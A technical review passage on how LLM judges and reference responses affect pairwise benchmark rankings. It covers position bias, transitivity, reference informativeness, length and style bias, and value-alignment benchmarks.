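Xu and colleagues attribute the changes in their rankings to non-transitivity and propose tournaments as the remedy. Yet they found no hard violations of transitivity in the 20 models' overall win rates. In all 1,140 possible groups of three, whenever one model beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third.

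Soft non-transitivity remained. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of comparisons against GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The formula therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Sampling error may account for part of this four-point difference.

Averaging could easily account for the rest. In the two-prompt example, the judge follows the formula perfectly on each prompt. Overall, A beats B in 52% of comparisons and B beats the reference at 0 in 69%, so the formula predicts that A beats that reference in about 71%. A actually wins 61%, a much larger error than the one between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Soft deviations in overall win rates are therefore weak evidence that a judge is inconsistent. Figures for individual prompts are stronger evidence because they don't average across prompts.

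Because the model-level win rates contain no cycles, only some reversals are possible here too. If model A beats the reference and model B loses to it, A ranks above B, and without cycles A must also beat B directly. A reference can therefore misorder two models only if both beat it or both lose to it. The same would be true for values if the overall win rates contain no cycles.

### How position bias produces cycles

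A judge with position bias can produce a cycle from three equally good responses. Suppose it always picks the response shown first when two are close. If A is shown first against B, B first against C, and C first against A, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Judging each pair in both orders turns all three comparisons into ties.

As a test, Xu and colleagues had the judge compare each pair only once, in random order. The results then contained a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Repeating the procedure 50 times gave an average soft deviation of 0.00054 in the overall win rates, compared with 0.00040 when the judge saw both orders twice.

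With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, comparing each pair of responses in both orders instead of one random order reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44%, with the smallest reduction when all three models were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, doing so slightly increased the number of transitivity violations. Response order affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons on more than 96% of prompts, and averaging opposite verdicts left many near-ties.

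Xu and colleagues argue that position bias isn't the only cause, because GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes non-transitive even when order affected none of the three comparisons. In the group of close models, however, this happened on only 1 of 217 such prompts, compared with 67 of the 588 prompts where order affected at least one comparison. For these models, position bias could therefore explain almost all of the non-transitive cases.

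Reducing position bias doesn't always improve transitivity. When the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason step by step before choosing, its verdicts changed less often with the order of the responses, but the number of non-transitive prompts in the same group rose from 68 to 153. Giving it a checklist of points to assess, without the reasoning, reduced the number slightly, to 64. This improvement is weaker than the one Feng and colleagues got from rubrics, so designers of value benchmarks shouldn't assume that detailed instructions will fix non-transitivity.

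Position bias can still be severe in newer judges. In *OSCAR*, Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response in more than 99% of judgments when shown each pair in both orders. Averaging the two orders removes the advantage of coming first but makes the judge look less sensitive to real differences. For nearly equal responses, the log-odds gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − *D*², where *D* is the judge's probability of picking the first of two equally good responses minus its probability of picking the second. A judge that picks the first 90% of the time has a *D* of 0.8, so 36% of the gap remains.

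Accounting for response position can change which model ranks first. On MT Bench data, a fit that ignored position put claude-v1 first. When Liu and colleagues included position in the fit, GPT-4 moved into first place, in agreement with human votes.

### Tests with newer judges

GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo date from 2023 or earlier, and several groups have since tested other judges. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) used responses to questions from MT Bench and Arena-Hard. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and recorded conflicting verdicts as ties. They then counted how many sets of four or five responses violated transitivity at least once.

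| Judge | Sets of four, standard method | Sets of four, combined probabilities | Sets of five, standard method | Sets of five, combined probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.42% | 8.07% | 54.69% | 17.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.26% | 3.79% | 37.03% | 8.46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.23% | 1.94% | 15.22% | 4.40% |
| GPT-4o | 11.70% | 2.83% | 24.33% | 6.01% |

The percentages look high partly because a set of five responses contains ten groups of three, and the whole set counts as a violation if any one group does. They aren't comparable with Xu and colleagues' figures for single groups of three.

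Most of the violations came from ties. To reduce them, Wang and colleagues summed the judge's probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie across both presentation orders, then took the most probable outcome. With the same judges and responses, this removed about three quarters of GPT-4o's violations, so most of its apparent inconsistency came from how the standard method recorded close calls.

Newer or more specialised models aren't always more consistent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is trained for reasoning, had violations in 44.61% of sets of four under the standard method, more than twice the rate for Llama-3.1-8B.

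Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, separated full cycles from violations that involve ties. They tested six judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma-3-12B, on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and 200 student essays that people had graded. When each pair was judged in both orders, the share of full cycles was 0.0% for every judge on both collections. Groups of three in which two pairs tied but the third did not made up 3.6% to 29.3% of all groups of three.

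This is good evidence that recent judges rarely produce full cycles when the criterion is fairly clear. It is weaker evidence about broad values, because ease of understanding is closer to a single scale than self-expression is, and because the judges were comparing human texts, not responses from language models.

Feng and colleagues found that judges' inconsistency was roughly 200% higher when the answers were closer in quality. They tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. In an easy version, the answers came from six models of different ability. In a hard version, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

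Feng and colleagues measure global consistency by the smallest number of verdicts that must change to produce a valid ranking, with ties allowed, so that figure isn't a rate of cycles. They count verdicts from both orders of the responses, so a judge that merely favours the first response also scores badly. Human judges did poorly on complex questions too, with about 6.5 verdicts per question having to change. Replacing the language model with people would therefore not guarantee a consistent ranking.

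### Whether cycles predict bad rankings

In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) examined whether inconsistent verdicts go with inaccurate rankings. GPT-5 and a smaller judge, M-Prometheus-14B, compared 20 models on MT Bench's 80 questions and four paraphrases of each. Prompts that produced more short cycles of inconsistent verdicts, some involving ties, tended to give rankings further from Chatbot Arena's.

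Brocai and Becker, however, compared judges and found no statistically significant association between violations and accuracy across all judges and both collections, though the sample had only 12 points. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B had far more violations than GPT-5.4-nano, but its ranking agreed with the teachers' almost as well, with a correlation of 0.676 against 0.691.

The two findings are compatible. Huang and colleagues compared prompts under the same judge, and a prompt that gets similar answers from all 20 models will probably produce both more cycles and a less reliable ranking. The cycles may only be a sign that the answers are close. Brocai and Becker combined many comparisons for each text, so errors on close pairs could cancel out. If a model is compared with only one reference, there are no comparisons with other opponents to correct such errors.

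Huang and colleagues also tested whether the Bradley–Terry model fitted the verdicts. With all of GPT-5's data included, it was "likely misspecified" on two of the eight types of task, but averaged over the tasks, it predicted new comparisons slightly better than raw pairwise win rates did. A single strength score per model was therefore still a useful summary, even where Bradley–Terry didn't fit perfectly.

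A judge can produce few cycles and still be wrong. If it treated every formally written response as more secular, its preferences could be perfectly transitive and still measure formality. Huang and colleagues delete the prompts with the most cycles to improve quality rankings, but a value benchmark shouldn't simply do the same. Those may be the prompts on which concern for the environment conflicts with participation, which researchers studying self-expression values would want to keep.

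### Finding the cause on a value dimension

None of these experiments asked a judge which response better expressed a value, so the frequency of cycles on value dimensions is unknown. The results on quality give some reason to expect few. Quality, like self-expression, has several parts, such as accuracy, completeness and style, but full cycles were rare once judges saw each pair of responses in both orders. Cycles may be more common on self-expression, though, because no part of it obviously outweighs the others, while a serious factual error can decide a comparison of quality by itself.

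A researcher who finds a reversal can look for the cause on individual prompts. If the judge uses one scale on a prompt, changing the reference can reverse the ranking of two responses only through random error. If the ranking holds on each prompt and only the average reverses, averaging caused the reversal, and the researcher should report results by topic. If the ranking keeps reversing on the same prompt after repeated judgments with the responses shown in both orders, the judge is probably using more than one criterion. Asking it about the environment, gender equality and participation separately would show whether the responses rank differently on those parts of the value.

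## How much information an extreme reference loses

A reference can put two models in the right order and still make the difference between them hard to detect. If every model beats the reference on a prompt, that prompt adds one win to every score, and the developer pays for judgments that don't help rank the models.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure this loss with a quantity they call informativeness. They take two evaluated models and one prompt, and check whether the two models receive different verdicts against the reference. Informativeness is the share of these checks that find a difference:

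$$I(r)=\frac{1}{N\binom{M}{2}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a<b}\mathbf{1}[v_{i,a}\neq v_{i,b}]$$

Here *N* is the number of prompts, *M* is the number of models, and *v<sub>i,a</sub>* is the verdict on model *a*'s response to prompt *i* against the reference *r*. The bracketed term is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match.

### Why wins and losses separate at most half the pairs

Suppose the judge returns only wins and losses, and *k* of the *M* models beat the reference on a prompt. The prompt distinguishes two models only if one won and the other lost, which is true of *k*(*M* − *k*) of the *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs. If *p* is the share of models that beat the reference, the share of pairs the prompt distinguishes is about 2*p*(1 − *p*).

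| Share of models that beat the reference | Share of pairs with different verdicts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 9.5% |

The approximation is slightly low when there are few models. With 22 models, 11 of which beat the reference, 121 of the 231 pairs (52%) differ.

If the judge is transitive, *p* is the share of models that rank above the reference on that prompt. A reference in the middle of the ranking is then the most informative, and one near either end loses most of the information. But the reference has to be in the middle on individual prompts. A reference that beat every model on half the prompts and lost to every model on the other half would win half its comparisons and still have an informativeness of zero.

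Measured informativeness can exceed 50% because many judges use more than two verdicts. Arena-Hard's judge uses five, so two models that both lose to the reference can still get different verdicts if one loses slightly and the other clearly. If all five verdicts were equally common, 80% of pairs would get different verdicts. A plain win rate counts slight and clear losses the same, so informativeness measured with five verdicts overstates how much information reaches the score.

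High informativeness isn't always a good sign either. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would reach 50%, the highest informativeness possible with only wins and losses. When Yorke reran the same judge on the same responses, the outcome changed on 43.4% of the prompts where the judge had scored the two responses equally, but on only about 5% of those where it had a strong preference. A reference close in quality to the evaluated models produces more near-ties, so some of the extra differences it reveals are probably noise.

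### Twenty-two models take turns as the reference

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of 22 models in turn as the reference on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. The judges were DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3 8B, all open models. Each judge compared every pair of models on every prompt, which made 866,250 comparisons in all.

The researchers then compared the ranking from each reference with the same judge's ranking from all pairs of models and with a human ranking based on Chatbot Arena scores from September 2025. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none.

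Rankings made with a reference from the middle of the field agreed best with the all-pairs ranking, and those made with a reference from the top or bottom agreed worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, agreement was 0.957 when Gemma 3 27B was the reference, compared with 0.827 for the low-ranked Llama 4 Maverick and 0.818 for o3, the strongest model.

With all five judge models, using o3 as the reference produced the ranking that agreed least with both the all-pairs ranking and the human ranking. When DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, on about 500 of the 750 prompts no other model beat o3, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that two thirds of the evaluation budget was wasted. o3 had the lowest informativeness of the 22 models, at 45.5%, and o3-mini had the highest, at 61.1%.

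Almost nothing could beat o3, yet its informativeness was 45.5%. If every verdict on those 500 prompts had been a plain loss, informativeness could have been at most about 17%. The rest must come from pairs in which one model lost clearly and the other lost slightly or tied. o3 was therefore probably a worse reference for benchmarks that report plain win rates than its informativeness suggests.

The evidence against weak references is less consistent. Under both GPT-OSS judges, Llama 4 Maverick agreed with the all-pairs ranking better than the average reference did, perhaps because those judges ranked it higher. But Falcon 40B, an early open model and a very weak reference, did badly in a smaller test with 11 models on AlpacaEval's prompts. Its correlation was 0.600, which means it put 11 of 55 pairs in the wrong order. The best two references, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, each put one pair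 in the wrong order.

The second-worst reference in that test was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, at 0.782. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judges' verdicts vary, reports that AlpacaEval 2 uses gpt-4-1106-preview as its fixed reference. If Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the same release, AlpacaEval 2 uses one of the worst references available for this group of models. Arena-Hard v2.0 fares better because its official reference for hard prompts is o3-mini.

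Across the 22 references, informativeness accounted for 59% of the variation in agreement with the all-pairs ranking when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge. Most of that relationship comes from the five least informative references. Without them, informativeness accounts for only about 6% of the variation, based on the published figures. A developer can use informativeness to rule out a bad reference, but it's a poor guide to which of several reasonable references is best.

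### Whether the reference matters as much as the judge

Developers usually put more thought into choosing a judge than choosing a reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that both choices deserve similar care, based on how well the resulting rankings agree with the human one:

| Judge | All pairs of models | Best reference | Worst reference | Gap between references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.562 | 0.371 | 0.191 |
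| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.581 | 0.371 | 0.210 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.505 | 0.200 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.505 | 0.276 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.410 | 0.229 | 0.181 |

Moving from the best reference to the worst lowers the correlation by 0.181 to 0.305, depending on the judge. Moving from the best judge to the worst, with all pairs compared, lowers it by 0.181, from 0.514 to 0.333. The paper's text gives this last figure as "1.81", but the correlations in its table show that this is a misprint.

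This comparison makes the reference look more important than it is. The gap between the best and worst of 22 options will usually be larger than the gap between the best and worst of five, even if the options vary equally, so standard deviations are a fairer comparison. The standard deviation of agreement with humans was between 0.042 and 0.066 across the references, depending on the judge, and about 0.07 across the five judges. Changing the judge therefore typically mattered at least as much as changing the reference. But the researchers included Qwen3 8B as a cheap alternative, and without it the gap between the best and worst judges falls from 0.181 to 0.095. The two effects can reasonably be called comparable, but the data don't show that either is larger.

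The size of the worst-case loss is also uncertain. In the paper's full results for each reference, the gaps range from 0.162 to 0.295. These differ somewhat from the gaps in its summary, and the paper doesn't explain why. Leaving out o3, the strongest model, reduces the gaps to between 0.133 and 0.200, so a developer who avoids using it as the reference removes a good part of the risk.

Agreement with the human ranking was modest for every reference. With DeepSeek-V3, the average over the 22 references was 0.480, so about 74% of pairs were in the same order as in the human ranking. Comparing all pairs raised this only to 0.495, and in the full results six single references did better than that. Since each of those references used less than a tenth of the data, their advantage is probably luck, or judge errors that cancelled out. Small differences between references in agreement with the human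 ranking therefore mean little. Agreement with the all-pairs ranking isolates the effect of the reference better, although that ranking includes all the judge's mistakes.

### How many prompts a benchmark needs

Low informativeness means a benchmark needs more prompts to tell two models apart. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate how many with a sign test. The test discards prompts where both models got the same verdict and counts how often each model did better on the rest.

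Suppose the better model comes out ahead on 55% of the informative prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs 617 informative prompts. If 61% of prompts are informative, the best rate in the experiment, the benchmark needs 617 / 0.61 ≈ 1,012 prompts in total. At 45%, roughly o3's rate, it needs 1,372. Both totals exceed the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0.

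| Better model's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total at 61% informativeness | Total at 45% informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

The 55% is the better model's share of the informative prompts, not its win rate against the reference. If the judge gives only wins and losses and half the prompts are informative, the better model gains a win on 27.5% of all prompts and the other model on 22.5%. Their win rates then differ by five percentage points, a common gap on a leaderboard.

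Even these totals are probably too low for close models. They use informativeness averaged over all pairs of models, but two similar models are likely to get the same verdict more often than two very different ones. The test also assumes that the developer knows in advance which model should be better. Without that assumption, it requires about 783 informative prompts instead of 617.

A test that uses the size of each preference as well as its direction needs fewer prompts. In the researchers' simulation, with 54% of prompts informative, it reduced the number needed from 1,143 to 930, which is still more than the benchmark has.

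Adding prompts does not make every reference reliable. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 50 to 750, the average single-reference ranking came to agree with humans about as well as the all-pairs ranking did at around 600 prompts. The ranking based on o3 stayed far behind. One likely reason is that a very strong reference changes which prompts affect the ranking, as well as how many. Models can raise their scores only on the few prompts where o3 is beatable, and adding more prompts of the same kinds doesn't correct that imbalance.

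### Earlier evidence on strong and weak references

A well-chosen reference can give nearly the same ranking as comparing every pair. Gao and colleagues ranked 18 models, from Vicuna-33B to GPT-4 Turbo, both by comparing every pair and by comparing models against a single reference, GPT-4-0314. They used Spearman's correlation, another measure of how similar two rankings are, to compare each ranking with Chatbot Arena's. If the judge sees each pair of responses in both orders, using a single reference takes about a ninth as many judgments.

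| Judge, on Arena-Hard prompts | All pairs | GPT-4-0314 as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.938 | 0.928 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.934 | 0.899 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.841 | 0.721 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.810 | 0.715 |

Gao and colleagues call a single reference an efficient strategy because most of the strong judges lost little by using one. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-72B lost about a tenth of a point or more, so a developer who saves money with both a cheap judge and a single reference may lose accuracy. Gao and colleagues also found that, with a fixed budget, judging more prompts is better than making more comparisons per prompt, which is another argument for a single reference.

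Here too, when each of the 18 models served as the reference in turn, stronger references tended to give worse agreement with Chatbot Arena under most of the strong judges. This supports Don-Yehiya and colleagues' finding about o3, although the trend is a downward slope rather than an inverted U. Together, the two studies make a stronger case against using the best model as the reference than against using a weak one.

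The correlations in Gao and colleagues' experiment could be much higher even if their references were no better, because Spearman's correlation usually gives larger numbers than Kendall's and the 18 models differed widely in ability. Among pairs of models with similar Chatbot Arena scores, agreement fell sharply for almost every judge. A reference that seems adequate across a wide range of models may therefore be much less useful for comparing two models of similar ability.

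Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Council*, had already changed their reference for this reason. They asked 20 models to respond to 100 emotional dilemmas and to judge one another's responses. In a trial on 5% of the data, other models beat the reference, GPT-4-0613, so often that the leading models were hard to separate. They suspected that its responses, which averaged 173 words against a suggested limit of 250, were too short. They replaced it with Qwen-1.5-32B, which had ranked in the middle in the trial, and many more models then had clearly different scores.

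The new reference may have caused a different problem. Qwen-1.5-110B, a larger model from the same family, finished first, ahead of GPT-4o, although it ranked only 20th on Chatbot Arena at the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could be "successor bias", an advantage for a model compared against a smaller version of itself. They didn't repeat the full experiment with another reference, so this remains a guess. On a value dimension, a related model might instead share the reference's leanings and score close to 50%, whatever those leanings are.

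### When to use a reference, and which one

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding a fixed reference where possible, because even their most informative one left 39% of the comparisons between models without a difference. Their decision tree starts from what the developer wants to find out:

1. If there is a natural reference, compare every model with it and draw no conclusions about other pairs. For example, a developer testing a new training method against similar existing ones would use the newly trained model as the reference.
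2. If there is no natural reference and there are at most three models, compare every pair. For three models, this takes no more judgments than comparing each with an outside reference.
3. If there are four or more models but the developer doesn't need a full ranking, compare only the pairs of interest and report those win rates.
4. If the developer does need a full ranking, choose a reference that existing leaderboards place away from the top and bottom, check its informativeness on a small sample, and report the informativeness with the results.

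The check in the last step takes only 80 comparisons for each candidate reference, using ten prompts and eight models. The researchers' estimates from ten prompts and at least eight of the 22 models had a correlation above 0.91 with informativeness on the full benchmark, and they consistently placed the strongest and weakest models among the three least informative references. A developer who reports the result should also state how many verdicts the judge could choose from, because 50% is the highest possible score when the judge can choose only a win or a loss, but an unremarkable score on a five-level scale.

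A good reference doesn't stay good, because which model ranks in the middle depends on the models being compared. If most of them are newer and stronger than o3-mini, then o3-mini becomes a weak and less informative reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise adjusting the reference to the models under evaluation. However, scores from before and after the change are not comparable, so a developer would have to run the older models again.

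Low informativeness is not a reason to avoid a model's own default response as the reference when testing whether tuning changed the model. Informativeness measures how well a reference separates several evaluated models, and a developer running this test isn't ranking models.

### References near one pole of a value dimension

Don-Yehiya, Gao, Zhao and their colleagues all asked judges which response was better, not which better expressed a value, so applying their results to values is an inference. If a judge decides which response is more secular, comparisons against a default response near the secular pole should be less informative, as comparisons against o3 were, because nearly every other response will lose to it.

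In the earlier example, with model A at 1 and model B at 0, the two models get different verdicts on 50% of prompts when the reference is at 0, but on only 16% when it is at −2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A has the better verdict on 73% of these informative prompts with either reference, so 27 of them are enough for the sign test. Getting 27 takes 54 prompts with the reference at 0 and 174 with the reference at −2.

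How much information a reference loses depends on its distance from the evaluated models rather than from the pole. The default responses in Zhang and colleagues' tests leaned secular. Such a response would be a poor reference for ranking models that developers had tuned to be traditional, but a good one for ranking other untuned models with a similar lean. A balanced response could be the extreme choice for those untuned models, since most of them would beat it on "more secular". The reference that best separates a group of models may therefore be far from neutral, and a developer who wants both a ranking and a midpoint may need a different reference for each.

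An extreme reference could also lose less information on values than on quality. A strong model tends to do well on most prompts, but a default response may be very secular on school prayer and near the middle on caring for elderly parents, so it would dominate the other models on only some prompts. Prompts that are irrelevant to the value make the reference look more informative than it is, because a judge that guesses on them will produce different verdicts by chance.

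A direct test would be feasible. Researchers could collect responses from 20 models to 200 prompts about traditional and secular values, and have a judge compare every pair in both orders on which response is more secular. That takes 76,000 judgments, less than a tenth of the number in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment. They could then use each model as the reference in turn, and also test a set of balanced responses as the reference with another 8,000 judgments. If the inference is right, both informativeness and agreement with the all-pairs ranking should be highest for references in the middle of the group and fall towards either end. Running the judge again on a sample of the pairs would show how much of the informativeness is noise.

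## Matched, opposed and multiple references

A reference closer to the evaluated models makes comparisons more informative, but it can still win or lose for reasons unrelated to values. The judge may favour the longer response, or the stored reference may be an unusual sample of what its model writes. Even a typical reference represents only one point on the value dimension. Researchers have tried to correct these problems by changing which references they use or how many they use.

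### Matching the reference's length

AlpacaEval compares a response with the same reference whether it is 50 or 500 words long. *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (Hu, Song et al., 2024) showed how easily a model can exploit this. The study used GPT-4 Preview as the reference, the judge and one of the evaluated models, so its expected win rate was 50%. With an added prompt asking for more informative, higher-quality responses, GPT-4 Preview won 70% of comparisons against itself.

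| Evaluated model | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15.47% | 29.89% | 14.42 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 Preview | 50.00% | 70.16% | 20.16 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.32% | 56.50% | 22.18 | 0.91 |

The prompt seems to have helped GPT-3.5 least in percentage points. But the log-odds gains, calculated here from the published win rates, are nearly equal, so GPT-3.5's smaller percentage-point gain probably reflects its distance from the reference.

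Hu and colleagues argue that judges reward information rather than length itself. Pasting GPT-4's response three times in a row pushed its win rate below 50%. When the researchers asked for concise or detailed responses without mentioning quality, the detailed ones won most often and the concise ones least.

They trace the preference for detail to training data. In 14 common preference datasets, the responses people chose were generally longer than those they rejected. Ten reward models, which score responses during training, all scored detailed responses highest, ordinary ones lower and concise ones lowest.

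AdapAlpaca controls for length by picking a reference from the same length interval as the evaluated response, so a long response faces a long reference. The researchers tested it on three sizes of Tulu 2, an open model, before and after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The training raised win rates on both AlpacaEval and AdapAlpaca, but the gain was larger on AlpacaEval, so part of the apparent improvement there came from longer responses.

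Length-controlled AlpacaEval (Dubois et al., 2024) keeps the original reference and corrects the score for length. It fits a regression that includes the difference in length between the two responses, then recalculates the win rate without the length term. Suppose a model's log-odds against the reference are 1, of which the regression attributes 0.6 to length. The raw win rate is 73%, and the remaining 0.4 gives a corrected win rate of 60%. A model compared with itself still scores 50%.

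Both corrections are harder to justify on a value dimension. A model tuned to be traditional may write longer responses because it adds a blessing and a paragraph about family. Correcting for length would then remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

Length-matched references may also differ in the values they express. Suppose the short reference is at 0 on the traditional-versus-secular scale and the long one is at 0.5. A brief model and a wordy model, both at 1, would score 73% and 62% although their values are identical. A researcher can test for this by having the judge compare the short and long references with each other. If they are equally secular, each length should win about half the time.

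### When the judge responds to style

Tone may matter even more than length. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum et al., 2024) changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge gave a preference on five criteria as well as overall. It then measured how closely each criterion tracked the overall score across models, averaging over four judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
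|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The judge gave its overall verdict and its verdict on style together, so a good overall impression could have raised the style score, rather than good style raising the overall verdict. A second experiment avoids this problem by altering the highest-scoring model's responses and measuring how much of its score it lost. The model lost 13% of its score when one important fact in each response was changed, 63% when the responses were compressed, and 96% when they were made sarcastic.

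These percentages aren't a fair measure of how much truth counts relative to tone, because one false statement affects a small part of a response, while sarcasm affects all of it. But they do show that a plainly written reference could be very easy to beat. Feuer and colleagues varied the design of Arena-Hard with a single judge and found that the choice of reference and the wording of the judge's instructions had the largest effects.

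The judges in these experiments were assessing overall quality. A judge asked the narrower question of which response is more secular may pay less attention to tone, but it may also treat a formal tone as a sign of traditional values. A researcher could test this by rewriting each reference in a different tone without changing its claims, then asking the judge which version is more secular. A win rate far from 50% would show that style affects the verdict, provided people had checked that the rewriting didn't change the content.

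### A stored reference is one sample

Language models usually give different responses to the same prompt, so a benchmark that stores one response per prompt has one sample of what the reference model might have written.

Suppose one of a model's four default responses to a prompt about grief mentions prayer. An evaluated model that never mentions prayer beats that response on "more secular" and ties with the other three. If a tie counts as half a win, its expected score is 62.5%. A benchmark that stores only one of the four responses records either 100% or 50%, depending on which one it stored.

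Across 100 prompts like this one, random variation in which sample is stored gives the overall score a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. For a topic with only ten prompts, the standard deviation is 6.8 points. Storing four samples per prompt would halve both figures but quadruple the number of judgments.

Running the benchmark again doesn't reveal this error, because every run uses the same stored responses. If those responses are unusually traditional, every evaluated model looks more secular than it should. Comparisons between models are less affected, since all of them face the same references. The reference's own score on the leaderboard doesn't reveal the error either, because it is 50% by definition.

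A better check is to generate a fresh set of responses from the reference model and have the judge compare them with the stored set. The fresh responses should win about half the time. If they don't, either the stored set is unrepresentative or the model has changed since the developer collected the stored responses.

With a fixed budget, adding prompts is usually better than adding samples, as Gao and colleagues found for comparisons of quality. Extra samples help most when the number of prompts can't grow, for example when a researcher wants to know how a model responds to one particular question.

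### Giving two models the same luck

Researchers can also control for chance when they sample responses from different models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler uses random numbers to pick one. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same random numbers for different models at each step, which in practice means running them with the same random seed, so two identical models would write identical responses.

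When each answer is simply right or wrong, sharing random numbers doesn't change the expected difference between two models' scores. It can, however, reduce the variance of that difference:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{separate}}=\mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}+2\,\mathrm{Cov}$$

Here Cov is the covariance between the two models' scores when they share random numbers. The covariance is positive if the models tend to succeed or fail together, and the researcher then needs fewer samples to tell them apart. On tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the method reached the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples.

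A win rate, by contrast, depends on which responses are paired. Suppose the reference model and two evaluated models, C and D, each write one of three responses depending on the random numbers drawn, and the judge always picks the more secular response. The table gives the position of each response.

| Random numbers | Reference | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
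| Second set | 1 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Third set | 2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

If each model draws its own random numbers, any of its responses can be compared with any reference response. Model C wins six of the nine possible comparisons (67%) and model D wins eight (89%). If the models share random numbers, only responses in the same row are compared. Model C then wins all three comparisons and model D wins two, so the ranking reverses.

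Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that this can happen to rankings of three or more models even with unlimited samples. They also find different win rates under the two methods when a strong language model judges responses to Chatbot Arena prompts. They conclude that one model's apparent advantage over another may come from randomness in generation.

Shared random numbers don't suit every benchmark. Users never see two responses generated with the same random numbers, so separate sampling better describes how often they would find one model more secular than another. Sharing holds the randomness constant, so it suits the narrower question of what tuning changed. It is also easiest to use for that question, because the method assumes that the models have the same token vocabulary and that the researcher controls the sampler. Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect it to save the most samples when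 the models are similar, such as tuned versions of the same original.

### A reference at each pole

Sampling more reference responses from one model gives a better estimate of where that model stands on the dimension, but the benchmark still compares the evaluated response with a single point. A benchmark can instead use a reference at each end of the dimension.

*Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ju and colleagues, 2025) presents NaVAB, a benchmark based on news sources from China, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. GPT-4 extracted statements of value from the articles. For each statement, it wrote a question that the statement answers and an opposing statement. The evaluated model answers the question in its own words, and a GPT judge decides which of the two statements the answer is closer to. The score is the share of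 answers judged closer to the original statement.

In a multiple-choice version, the evaluated model chooses between the two statements itself. The table compares the versions on statements that express a news source's own position.

| Model | US, multiple choice | US, free answer | Germany, multiple choice | Germany, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.510 | 0.275 | 0.488 | 0.277 |
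| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.908 | 0.454 | 0.878 | 0.429 |
| Mixtral | 0.925 | 0.509 | 0.816 | 0.508 |
| GPT-4 | 0.905 | 0.503 | 0.749 | 0.479 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.915 | 0.498 | 0.757 | 0.475 |

Shi and colleagues consider both versions generally reliable because the free-answer scores are about half the multiple-choice scores across models and countries. But the two versions can rank models differently. On the German statements, Llama 3.1 Instruct scores well above GPT-4 in multiple choice but below it in free answers.

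A free-answer score near 50% is also hard to interpret. The model may take the source's side on half the questions and the opposite side on the rest, or it may give balanced answers throughout, which the judge has to assign to one side or the other. The base model's score of 0.275 is doubtful for a different reason. Base models are not trained to follow instructions, so some of its answers may have been unusable, and counting those as wrong would lower the score regardless of the model's values.

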